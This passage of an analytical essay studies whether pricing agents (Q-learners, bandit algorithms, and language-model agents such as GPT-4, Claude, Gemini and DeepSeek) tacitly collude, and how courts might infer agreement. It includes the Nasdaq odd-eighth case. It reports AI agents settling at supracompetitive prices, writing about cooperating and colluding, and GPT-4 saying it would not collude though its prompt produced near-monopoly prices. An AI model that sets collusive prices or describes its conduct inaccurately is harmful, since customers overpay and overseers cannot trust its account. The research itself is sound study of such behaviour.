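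Prices ended above the competitive level under both instructions. Under the second, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Under the first, they were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, Fish and colleagues repeat the test of the first instruction with GPT-5.2, released two years after the original experiment. Prices averaged 1.79, so they stayed above the competitive level even with a much more capable model.

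When the researchers asked agents given the first instruction whether a lower price sells more, the agents consistently answered yes. The extra sentence about undercutting therefore gave the agents no new information, but it seems to have changed what they focused on.

This matters for attribution because neither instruction mentions cooperation or retaliation, so a manager could choose the first one without any reason to expect near-monopoly prices. Asking the software would not help much. When the researchers asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

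The agents' notes suggest that one reason for the high prices was that agents wanted to avoid price wars. Of 88,419 sentences describing plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and in 221 of those the agent seemed to want to avoid one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the first instruction.

A stated reason may not be the real one, and 239 sentences is a small sample, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affect prices. They rewound the markets to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and deleted its other notes. The next price was 0.039 higher on average, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. They deleted the notes both times, so the deletion can't explain the opposite results, and the content of the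 plans did influence the price.

The evidence that GPT-4 punished price cuts is weaker. The researchers estimated how each agent's price varied with the previous period's prices, rather than forcing a cut and watching the response, as Calvano and colleagues had. Under the first instruction, when the rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower. Under the second, the response was about a fifth of a cent, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. These averages could hide sharp responses to large cuts, but a one-cent response would not deter many sellers from undercutting. The agents may have set their prices to avoid a price war that their rivals were unlikely to start.

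These notes come closer to an understanding than anything in a Q-learning table, because they are about what a competitor might do. But fear of a competitor's response also keeps prices up in lawful interdependent pricing. One of the inserted sentences advised avoiding large price cuts "to prevent a price war and potential loss in profit", a reason the steel-rail makers could also have given for their $28 price. The sentence does not suggest that the competitor had accepted anything, or that it expected the agent to hold back.

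How high prices go also depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available model. The first instruction again produced higher prices than the second, but prices were lower than in the original experiment. They ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of markets with the first instruction and 29 percent with the second, and the average price with the second instruction was below the competitive level.

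### Sellers that differ from each other

In most of these experiments, the two sellers ran copies of the same program. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests what happens when the sellers differ. Its agents used a small DeepSeek reasoning model in the same market for up to 1,000 periods, stopping early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods in a row. The prompt made each agent either patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, or impatient, with a discount factor of 0, so that only the current period counted.

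The table shows average prices over ten markets for each pair. The pairs that included a Q-learning agent never settled, so their figures are averages of the lower of the two final prices.

| Pair of sellers | Price | Above competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
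| Larger model and smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent, fixed | 1.51 | 2% |

The result for impatient agents fits the theory of repeated games. In another test, however, Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, and prices hardly changed. The agents even wrote about price wars more often. That instruction gave no discount rate, whereas a discount factor of 0 means ignoring later profit completely. A firm that tells its agent to prefer earlier profit, without specifying how strongly, may therefore not get more competitive prices.

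Unequal data matters because a seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice. Suppose B notices A's cuts with probability r and both sellers otherwise follow the grim trigger. With the profits used earlier, A keeps its price high only if

d ≥ 5 / (5 + 4r).

If B detects every cut, r is 1 and the threshold stays at 5/9. If B detects half of them, the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 0.71. If B detects none, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

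In one of the experimental markets where the sellers had unequal data, the better-informed seller raised its price to see whether the other would follow. The other could not see the increase and stayed at 1.60. The first seller then began to undercut it and settled at 1.55. The higher price could not have been an offer in the contract sense, because the other seller could not see it.

The mixed pairs also show how misleading one agent's notes can be. A language-model agent wrote, "I aim to foster cooperation and long-term profitability for both sellers," but its competitor was a Q-learning agent with a fixed table, which could not adapt in response. Someone who read only the first agent's notes might think the two were forming an understanding. The notes are good evidence of how that agent described its own strategy, but they reveal very little about its competitor.

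*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* concludes that mixing types of algorithm prevents coordination, because a Q-learning agent cannot interpret a language model's signals. A simpler explanation, at least for the agent that was still learning, is that it had too little time. It updated one cell of its table per period, so in 1,000 periods it could not visit all 3,375 cells even once. The experiment shows that such a pair doesn't coordinate quickly, but the pair might still coordinate later.

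Differences in model size had little effect on the final price, although the mismatched pair took more than twice as long to settle as two copies of the larger model. In the market the researchers describe in detail, the larger model held a fairly steady price while the smaller one tried many prices and gradually moved towards it. In *Text Messaging*, Judge Posner considered it lawful to follow a leader's price in this way.

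### Four models in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used four sellers run by the cheapest current models from four companies: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. The models were instructed to seek long-run profit, with no mention of coordination or undercutting. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, each in 20 markets of 200 periods. The table's collusion index is the same measure as the profit gain. A market counts as settled if prices almost stopped changing in the last 50 periods.

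| Sellers | Collusion index | Settled markets out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 |

In most of the GPT sellers' markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, so the sellers' negative score does not mean that they competed. Agents can therefore set prices well above the competitive level without coordinating on anything.

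Mixing models did not reliably reduce the index. The market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored higher on it than a market with four of either, while the market with one seller of each model ended near competitive profits on average. Most of the differences between individual mixtures could be due to chance once Lee allows for the number of comparisons, but the evidence is strongest for the market with one of each.

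Sellers' opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller in every market opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices usually fell over the first 30 periods and then stayed where they were, so markets that included Gemini tended to settle at a higher level. Gemini's opening price can't have been the kind of offer Posner described, which rivals accept by following, because Gemini chose 3.00 before it had seen any rival's price and chose the same number whichever models it faced. Identical opening prices from four Gemini sellers show only that they were copies of one model.

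It is also unclear whether punishment kept these prices up. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices after about half of all new undercuts. Later they did so only about a fifth of the time, although by then their prices were stable and often high. Lee counts any price at least one cent lower as an undercut, so the sellers may have ignored trivial differences while still being ready to respond to large ones. A forced cut of 30 or 40 cents would have tested this. Without that test, the stable prices could reflect coordination or merely agents that had stopped changing their prices.

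In markets with two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers earned less because they kept their prices higher, at 1.85 on average compared with 1.79 for the DeepSeek sellers. A court looking for the firm that led prices up would find one that earned less than the firms that followed it.

The agents' notes use the language of agreement far more than GPT-4's did. Gemini and Claude used a form of "cooperate" or "coordinate" in about half of all periods and a form of "collude" in more than a fifth. If a manager had written such notes, a plaintiff would use them as central evidence. Lee treats the notes only as descriptions, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price.

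The agents' notes were sometimes plainly wrong. In four of the twenty all-Gemini markets, prices settled at 3.00, which was the sellers' opening price and far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative equilibrium that no firm had any reason to leave, though any of them could have earned more by cutting its price. They used the language of a shared understanding, but they misjudged their own interests and had no accurate view of their rivals' intentions.

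Talk of price wars doesn't mean the same thing in every model either. Among GPT-4 agents, more frequent mentions of price wars went with higher prices. In Lee's markets, DeepSeek mentioned them more than any other model, in 53 percent of periods, yet all-DeepSeek markets were much more competitive than all-Gemini or all-Claude markets. A court would need to know how a particular model's words relate to its prices before it could treat the words as evidence of a plan.

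### From simulated markets to real ones

Training time was once the main reason to doubt that learning agents could keep prices high this way outside a simulation. With mid-range settings, the agents in Calvano and colleagues' study needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years for a shop that changed its price every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, but a firm would still have to endure a long stretch of random prices.

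Firms could train their agents in a simulation first, but this is of limited help because each agent mostly learns to deal with one particular rival. When agents that had learned to coordinate were paired with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Two firms that trained their agents separately would therefore not start out coordinating.

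Language models remove most of the delay. The patient pairs in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* settled after about 195 periods, which is a little over six months of daily prices or eight days of hourly ones. Lee's all-Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 periods. In a 2021 review, Dorner thought it was probably too early to change antitrust law to deal with self-learning agents in real markets, but slow training is no longer a good reason for that view. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

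Adding sellers usually makes coordination harder, but the size of the effect varies across experiments. For Q-learning agents, the profit gain fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Some of that drop came from the agents' larger Q-tables, which they had no extra time to explore. With more exploration, three sellers reached about 0.75.

The language-model agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* charged 2.00 with three sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. The last two prices are still above the competitive level. Lee calculates that the competitive price in the same market is about 1.33 with four sellers, so 1.63 is about 23 percent too high. The competitive price with five sellers is lower still, so 1.51 is at least 13 percent too high. Comparing both prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, gives markups of only 11 and 3 percent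 and makes competition look nearly restored when it isn't. Coordination became slower and less stable as the number of sellers grew, and five sellers never settled within 1,000 periods.

Real markets also change in ways that these simulations mostly leave out. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 0.6 and punishments became so mild that undercutting was often profitable. They did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs that its rival cannot see. If such changes occur, a price cut might be an attempt to win customers or a response to cheaper supplies, and an agent that punished every cut would start many pointless price wars.

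The legal inference also varies with the agent, because it depends partly on how often such agents reach high prices by themselves. In Lee's experiment, profits came close to the monopoly level in 17 of 20 all-Claude markets but in only 5 of 20 all-DeepSeek ones. The same high prices would therefore be weaker evidence of a secret agreement between firms using Claude than between firms using DeepSeek. A court could not safely apply either figure to a different model, or even to the same model with a differently worded instruction.

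## High matching prices that arise without coordination

Two sellers can charge the same high price for years without either responding to the other. The mark-up programs described earlier did this because each followed its own formula. Learning agents can do it too, and some even cut their prices after a rival does, which makes them easy to mistake for agents that coordinate.

### Common causes

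Suppose the mark-up programs are setting A's and B's prices when the wholesale cost rises from 20 to 22. A's program adds 30 percent, so its price goes from 26 to 28.60. B's program follows the manufacturer's suggested price, so B's price also rises if the manufacturer raises that price on the same day. Shared demand data can also make prices move together. If two hotels buy the same forecast of visitor numbers, both will raise their rates for the weekend of a marathon and lower them in the off-season. These prices may be high without being supracompetitive, because the competitive price also rises with costs and demand.

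Software makes uncoordinated price changes coincide more exactly. Dorner lists quicker reactions to improved supply conditions among the possible benefits of pricing algorithms. Two programs that read the same cost data every hour will routinely change their prices in the same minute, which would look suspicious if two managers did it.

A common cause can also produce prices that look like punishment. Suppose the wholesale cost falls on Monday and recovers a week later, and B's software updates a day after A's. The price record shows A cutting its price, B cutting a day later, and both prices climbing back. The cost data would explain this pattern, but the prices alone are also consistent with a reward-punishment strategy. A forced price cut avoids this confusion, because the tester changes A's price while the wholesale cost stays the same.

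### Learners that don't know they have a rival

A bandit algorithm tracks the average earnings from each of its own actions and uses those averages to choose what to do next. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied pairs of these algorithms in markets like A and B's, where each seller chooses between a high price and a low price. The algorithms had no information about a rival's prices or even its existence, yet in many pairs both ended up pricing high.

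The outcome depends on how often the two sellers happen to try the same price in the same week. The table shows two possible twenty-week records of trials, using the profits from A and B's market.

| | Unrelated trials | Synchronised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks when both price high | 5 | 8 |
| Weeks when only A prices high | 5 | 2 |
| Weeks when only B prices high | 5 | 2 |
| Weeks when both price low | 5 | 8 |
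| A's average profit from pricing high | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| A's average profit from pricing low | 10.5 | 7.8 |

When the trials are unrelated, A's averages are correctly higher for the low price. When they are synchronised, B is usually pricing low whenever A does, so A seldom earns the 15 from undercutting, and its averages are higher for the high price. B's averages are the same as A's, so both will price high.

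More generally, let h be the share of A's high-price weeks in which B also priced high, and l the share of A's low-price weeks in which B also priced low. A's average is 2 + 8h from the high price and 15 − 9l from the low one, so the high price looks better when

8h + 9l > 13.

If B prices high in a share q of weeks regardless of what A does, then h is q and l is 1 − q. The left-hand side becomes 9 − q, which cannot reach 13, so unrelated trials always favour the low price in the long run.

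Identical learners that make no random choices stay synchronised. One common type, the upper confidence bound algorithm, adds a bonus to the average profit of any action it has seldom tried, then picks the action with the highest total. Two copies start with no data, so they make the same first choice, earn the same profit and keep making the same choices from then on. Because their prices always match, they only ever earn 10 or 6, and they settle on the high price. Hansen, Misra and Pai found this outcome in 2021 for a version of the algorithm tuned to their market, though it was sensitive to noise in the profits. Douglas and colleagues have since proved that identical, non-random bandit algorithms in general reach the same outcome, provided that they try each price at least once.

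If two learners each pick a price at random in a fixed share of weeks forever, they never settle on the high price. But a firm has reason to avoid such a learner, because the learner keeps losing money on prices that its own data show to be bad.

Learners whose experiments fade out can end up at either price. If the experiments fade slowly, Douglas and colleagues' rule of thumb implies that A and B would probably both price high only if their profit from both pricing low were below 4 instead of 6. Early competition makes the high price more likely to prevail, because weeks in which both price low reduce the low price's average profit. Two programs that have no model of each other can therefore produce a price war followed by lasting high prices, which might look as if the firms had learned to fear each other.

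Learners don't have to be identical to end up both charging high prices. Douglas and colleagues simulated 73,000 markets in which two upper confidence bound learners gave different bonuses to rarely tried prices, and 41.3 percent ended with both pricing high. When the bonuses were the same but one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7 percent of 71,000 markets ended that way. Small changes in profits or settings could reverse the result, so even someone who had read both programs might not be able to predict it.

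These high prices do not depend on any threat. Suppose both sellers have priced high for 100 weeks when A starts to undercut. B can't see A's price, but its profit drops from 10 to 2. If B's average profit at the low price is 6 and it picks the price with the higher average, it will keep pricing high until A has undercut it for more than 100 weeks. A would earn 15 a week during that time. A had kept its price high because it missed this opportunity, not because of how B would eventually respond.

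Douglas and colleagues point out that their model leaves out many of the plus factors courts look for, such as conduct against a firm's own interest and efforts to communicate. The model still produces high prices, so high prices are poor evidence of those factors.

### Too little exploration and coupled estimates

Q-learning agents can miss profitable price cuts too. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes reported in 2022 that agents with no memory of past prices still settled on prices well above cost, even though such agents cannot follow a reward-punishment strategy.

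*Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (Calvano and colleagues, 2023) traced this result to how the agents explored. Each agent started with profit estimates that were far too high. Trying a price lowered the estimate for that price, so the agent tried another, until the estimates matched the profits it was earning. The agent never chose prices at random, so it could stop trying new ones without finding out that undercutting had become profitable.

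To test this explanation, Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers of identical products with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Memoryless agents that explored at random nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those that started with inflated estimates settled at much higher prices. Agents with a memory but almost no concern for future profit showed the same difference. Patient agents that had a memory and explored at random earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. They also punished forced price cuts, which the memoryless and impatient agents with high prices did not do.

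*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a case that is harder to recognise, which it calls spontaneous coupling. The agents have no memory of past prices and keep one estimate of how profitable each price is. When two such agents, A and B, are both pricing high, each bases its estimate for the high price on weeks in which the other also priced high. A then tries the low price, earns 15 and starts to prefer it. B's profit falls, so B soon moves to the low price as well. Both now earn 6 a week, which lowers their estimates for the low price. Meanwhile, they seldom try the high price, so its estimate stays close to its earlier level. Eventually the low price looks worse to both of them, and they return to the high price at nearly the same time. Their profits rise to 10, which seems to confirm the choice, until another experiment starts the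 cycle again.

In a price record, this looks like a cut, a retaliation, a period of low prices and a reconciliation. Each agent forgoes the 15 while its rival prices high, and lowers its price after its rival does, so the pair shows both signs that earlier separated a learned punishment from the mark-up programs. But B's agent lowers its price only because its own profits have changed. If someone switched off learning in B's agent and then forced A to cut, B's price would stay the same, whereas an agent with a learned punishment rule would still respond.

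The cycles depend on agents updating their estimates for rarely used prices more slowly than their other estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling disappears if an agent updates all its estimates at the same speed, for example by calculating what each price would have earned.

Critics suspect that the original Q-learning experiment by Calvano and colleagues contains similar errors. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that the apparent collusion of such agents results from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. Lambin has also argued that simultaneous learning causes the high prices, that the apparent punishments are spurious, and that misreading them has led to misguided policy. *Learning to Charge More* supports part of this case by proving that, for any number of firms, high prices can lock in once experimentation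 ends.

The criticism is convincing for agents that lack memory or patience, but less so for the original experiment, whose agents explored at random. If faulty learning alone had produced their high prices, removing their memory or patience should have made little difference, but it made prices competitive. Lambin and a co-author also pointed out that the agents punished price rises as well as cuts. Calvano and colleagues reply that a grim trigger can also punish both, though they admit that it is puzzling for agents to learn one.

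*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) weakens the objection that high prices depend on agents gradually ceasing to experiment. It studies two-price markets in which agents remember one period and never stop experimenting. Because the agents keep moving between strategies, the study measures how much time they spend on each. In some markets, they spent most of their time pricing high after a period in which both had charged the same price, and low after any other. When both agents follow this rule, a price cut leads to one period of low prices, and then both return to the high price.

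Whether the rule prevails depends mainly on how much better its best choices are than the alternatives, because a run of unlucky experiments can easily make a slightly better choice look worse. The rule would not hold between A and B, since an undercutter would gain more from undercutting than it would lose from one week of low prices. Meylahn and Schäfer have therefore shown that Q-learners can coordinate even if their exploration does not fade, but not that they will do so in most markets.

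Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel make a more practical objection in *Artificial Collusion*, which first circulated in 2022 and appeared in *Management Science* in 2026. They find that Q-learners reach collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and that the first alternative pricing rule they considered outperforms Q-learning, so a firm would have little reason to keep using Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in pricing.

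These are good reasons not to assume that a real firm's agent behaves like a simulated Q-learner, but other agents could still coordinate. Calvano and colleagues point to a different kind of reinforcement learner that coordinates much faster, and language-model agents need far less time than either.

### High prices without threats

Economists usually attribute supracompetitive prices to threats or to a seller that fails to maximise its profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a market that seems to have neither. Two sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1, and a buyer always takes the cheaper offer. Competition would bring the price close to 0, and a monopolist would charge 1.

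One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, and the algorithm brings its average per round towards zero. The other seller draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, whatever the learner does.

Suppose the fixed seller's price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest when p is 0.5, so the learner learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 a round on average. The fixed seller makes the sale in the half of rounds when its price is below 0.5. Its average price in those rounds is 0.25, so it earns 0.125 a round on average. The buyer therefore pays 0.375 on average, far more than the competitive price, even though the fixed seller picks its prices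 at random.

A better-chosen distribution raises the average price to about 0.74, with each seller earning about half of that. When there are 100 possible prices, this distribution makes every price from 0.36 to 0.98 almost equally profitable for the learner. A small extra chance that the fixed seller will charge 0.99 leads the learner to usually charge 0.98. The fixed seller then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price.

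Neither firm has much reason to change its software. The learner already earns as much as it can against the fixed seller's prices, and if the fixed seller lowered them, the learner would gradually lower its own. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a pair can be in equilibrium even if each firm is free to adopt any algorithm, provided the learner also has no swap regret, meaning that it could not have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another in every round where it charged that price.

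Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include cases like this. Hartline (2026) disagrees in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, arguing that collusion requires both sellers to be complicit and that the learner is behaving competitively. The learner only finds the best price for the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm should.

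Hartline is right about coordination, which requires each seller to respond to the other. Here only the learner responds. The fixed seller's firm may have chosen its prices expecting the learner to follow, but then one firm would be exploiting another's software, with no second party to an agreement. Customers would still overpay. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, similarly argue that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can set off higher prices in a competitive market without collusion. Hartline also warns that a regulator may find it hard to tell a manipulative seller from one that sets its prices naively.

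### The same model on both sides

In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 before seeing any rival's price. If two firms use the same model to set prices, their prices may match from the first day without any communication between them.

Matching opening prices are weak evidence of agreement when both firms use a model that tends to open at the same price. Suppose two managers choosing separately among 20 plausible prices would match one time in twenty, while managers who had agreed would match every time. A match would then multiply the odds of an agreement by twenty. But if both firms use a model that always opens at 3.00, their opening prices will match whether or not the managers agreed, so the match doesn't change the odds.

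Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel draw nearly the opposite conclusion about Q-learning experiments. They think the synchronisation between the simulated firms suggests an explicit cartel agreement, because the firms use the same algorithm, settings and possible prices and start at the same moment. Real competitors would be unlikely to match so closely by chance. This argument is reasonable for a custom-built learner with many settings, but much weaker for language models. A few companies supply many of the most popular models, so two firms can easily choose the same one independently.

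Matching prices reflect two separate decisions only if the agents could have chosen differently. Two identical programs with no randomness and the same inputs must give the same price, so it is more accurate to call this one decision made twice than an agreement. Language-model agents at different firms will usually have different instructions, costs and price histories, and their answers may vary even when these are the same. If their prices still match, each agent has made its own decision, although their shared training made the match more likely.

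Agents that know they are alike are harder to classify. Suppose A's agent believes that B uses the same model and will therefore make the same choice. Only two outcomes then seem possible, a profit of 10 if both price high and 6 if both price low. Pricing high looks better even if the market opens for only one week and no punishment is possible. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrational" in the 1980s. It is controversial because A's choice doesn't cause B's, and whatever B does, A would earn more by pricing low.

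If both agents reasoned this way, each would have a correct belief about the other's thinking, which bandits and simple Q-learners cannot have. That is closer to a shared understanding than anything else in these cases. It is still not an agreement under the objective theory, because each agent has only predicted what the other will do by examining itself, and neither has given the other any sign of commitment.

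### Information that learning agents cannot avoid taking

A court has strong reason not to treat every response between two agents as a sign of agreement. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a broad class of learning agents cannot always avoid taking valuable information from one another, even if each agent sees only what its own options would have earned.

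An agent counts as having gained valuable information if it earns more than it would have by always taking its best single action. To do so, it must have switched actions at the right times, so its choices must have tracked what the other side was doing.

Their proof starts from a simple case. An agent chooses among three options for 100 rounds, and the profits change halfway through.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
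|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first 50 rounds | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Each of the last 50 rounds | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent has no swap regret, ignoring small errors. It must choose option 1 throughout the first half, because the profits might never change and it would then regret any other choice. This earns it 25. In the second half, it can choose option 1 at most 25 times, because beyond that it would have done better to replace option 1 with option 3 from the start. It can't choose option 3 in these rounds, because option 2 earns 1 more. It must therefore choose option 2 at least 25 times, so its total profit is at least 25 − 25 + 25 = 25.

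Choosing only option 1 would have lost 25, and choosing only one of the other options would have earned nothing. Because the agent learned well, it necessarily profited from information about the change. The full proof replaces the change in profits with a rival that learns gradually.

The theorem shows only that there are games in which agents cannot avoid taking information, and A and B's market may not be one of them. It also assumes that the rival moves gradually towards better options, though many standard learning algorithms do. Even so, it shows that well-designed learning agents can be linked, whereas the work on coupling might suggest that such links come only from poor design.

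These links don't necessarily raise prices. Hartline and other researchers had already shown that when both sellers in a market have no swap regret, average prices become competitive. If agents respond to each other both when they compete and when they coordinate, a response is weak evidence of coordination and even weaker evidence of agreement. Hartline and colleagues warn that banning all implicit exchange of information could rule out the algorithms that find competitive prices.

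Whether the response made undercutting unprofitable is more informative. It did for the patient Q-learners in the original experiment by Calvano and colleagues, but not for the bandits that could have undercut each other for 100 weeks. The table compares what an investigator would see in each of the cases above.

| Mechanism | Price record | Response to a rival's cut | Is an understanding plausible? |
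|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Prices move together with costs, demand or the season | None, though a shared fall in costs can look like one | No |
| Learners unaware of a rival | Experiments, then steady high prices | Usually none at first, but possibly a switch after a long fall in profit | No |
| Too little exploration or coupled estimates | Steady high prices, or cycles between high and low | None from memoryless agents once learning stops; coupled agents that are still learning cut and later return | No |
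| Learner against a fixed strategy | High on average, but often not matching | The learner adapts gradually; the fixed seller never responds | No, though one firm may be exploiting the other |
| Same model on both sides | Prices may match from the first day | Depends on the model; similarity alone produces none | Only if each agent reasons about how the other will think |

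## Trading agents and inference from quotes and orders

Sellers A and B can each see what the other charges, but traders often can't see who they are competing against because many financial markets show orders without names. Prices also carry information about value. A share price may jump because a rival has started trading more aggressively, because somebody has good news about the company, or because somebody needs to buy shares that day.

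The matching conduct can also look different. Dealers may all keep their spreads wide, or traders with valuable information may all place smaller orders than they would under competition. Human dealers on Nasdaq kept their spreads wide for years, and the investigation that followed shows how much of such a case can rest on quotes alone.

### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers, or market makers, could quote most stocks in eighths of a dollar, and they posted their quotes on a shared screen. Small investors usually traded at the best buying and selling prices across all dealers. The gap between those two prices is the inside spread.

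Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. They quoted in quarters of a dollar instead, so the inside spread could not fall below 25 cents.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes*, found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. They also found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft changed together.

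Dealers' costs can't have halved overnight, so costs alone do not explain the old spreads. The dealers' simultaneous move is less surprising, since they could all read the same newspapers. More than 100 of their representatives had also met at the offices of Bear Stearns on 24 May, where wide spreads were the main agenda item.

### Explanations without collusion

Some economists thought the structure of the market could explain the missing eighths. In a practice known as preference trading, brokers often sent customers' orders to a favoured dealer, who filled them at the best price on the screen even if another dealer had posted it. A dealer who narrowed the inside spread therefore reduced every dealer's earnings on those orders, including its own, and might attract few new orders. In A and B's market, this would be like undercutting and earning much less than 15. *Why Nasdaq market makers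 avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that preference trading accounts for the pattern and that each stock's economic characteristics explain which fractions its dealers used.

Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, show that a minimum price step can keep spreads above cost even when dealers compete. For example, if making a market costs a dealer 15 cents a share, a spread of one eighth of a dollar (12.5 cents) loses money, and the next possible spread is 25 cents.

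These explanations fit years of wide spreads better than they fit a change within a day, because neither order routing nor the price step is likely to have changed that fast. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes*, studied stocks that moved from Nasdaq to an exchange. Spreads dropped at once for stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not for the others. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers. The result is less decisive than it looks, because a stock that leaves Nasdaq also leaves its order-routing practices behind, so the structural explanation predicts a drop too.

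### What the recordings added

The Justice Department sued 24 dealers in July 1996 after a two-year investigation. The Department's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) sets out the evidence and the settlement. The Department had found a rule that traders called a tradition or a matter of professional ethics. A dealer had to quote in quarters if the gap between its buying and selling prices was at least 75 cents. It could use odd eighths only after narrowing that gap.

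Suppose a dealer was offering to buy at $20 and sell at $20.75, and wanted to attract sellers by raising its bid an eighth of a dollar, to $20.125. Under the convention, it also had to lower its selling price, for example to $20.625. It then risked having to sell shares when it wanted to buy them, so the convention made even a small improvement in price risky.

Nobody could tell the Department how the convention had begun, and there was no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers. The Department still argued that the convention had developed over the years into the "conscious commitment to a common scheme" that *Monsanto* requires. The table groups the evidence by source.

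| Evidence | Source | Could interdependent pricing explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no odd eighths from dealers with wide spreads | Quote records | Yes |
| Narrower spreads after the publicity | Quote records | Yes, if dealers feared lawsuits |
| Frequent odd eighths on an anonymous trading system | Quote records | Yes |
| Dealers passing up odd-eighth quotes they would have liked to post | Mostly testimony | Partly |
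| New traders learning the rule and expecting other firms to follow it | Testimony | Partly |
| Refusals to trade with dealers who narrowed spreads | Mostly testimony | Partly, as punishment for a price cut |
| Phone calls telling rivals to correct their quotes | Recordings and testimony | No |

The anonymous system was Instinet, where dealers traded with each other and with large institutions. In the ten heavily traded stocks the Department checked, dealers used odd eighths 40 to 50 percent of the time on Instinet but almost never on Nasdaq. The Department treated this difference as evidence of conspiracy because the same firms were trading the same stocks at the same time.

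The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained the contrast differently in its own report. It said that anonymity played a part, but that the more important reason was that an Instinet quote did not change Nasdaq's inside spread, and so did not change the prices at which dealers traded with the public. A dealer with no agreement would have had the same reason to quote generously on Instinet and hold back on Nasdaq. The contrast is good evidence that the dealers considered how their Nasdaq quotes affected the market, but it doesn't show that they had agreed.

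The phone calls are much harder to explain that way. Several dealers routinely taped their traders' lines, and the Department listened to about 4,500 hours of recordings. In one call, a trader complains to someone at another firm that a colleague there is quoting in eighths, and says "he's embarrassing your firm". In another, two assistants agree that they sometimes wish they could offer stock at an odd eighth, but that they would readily give that up to keep the spread. The traders who complain treat a competitive price as if it broke some rule, as Foley did when calling the estate agent who had gone back to 6 percent.

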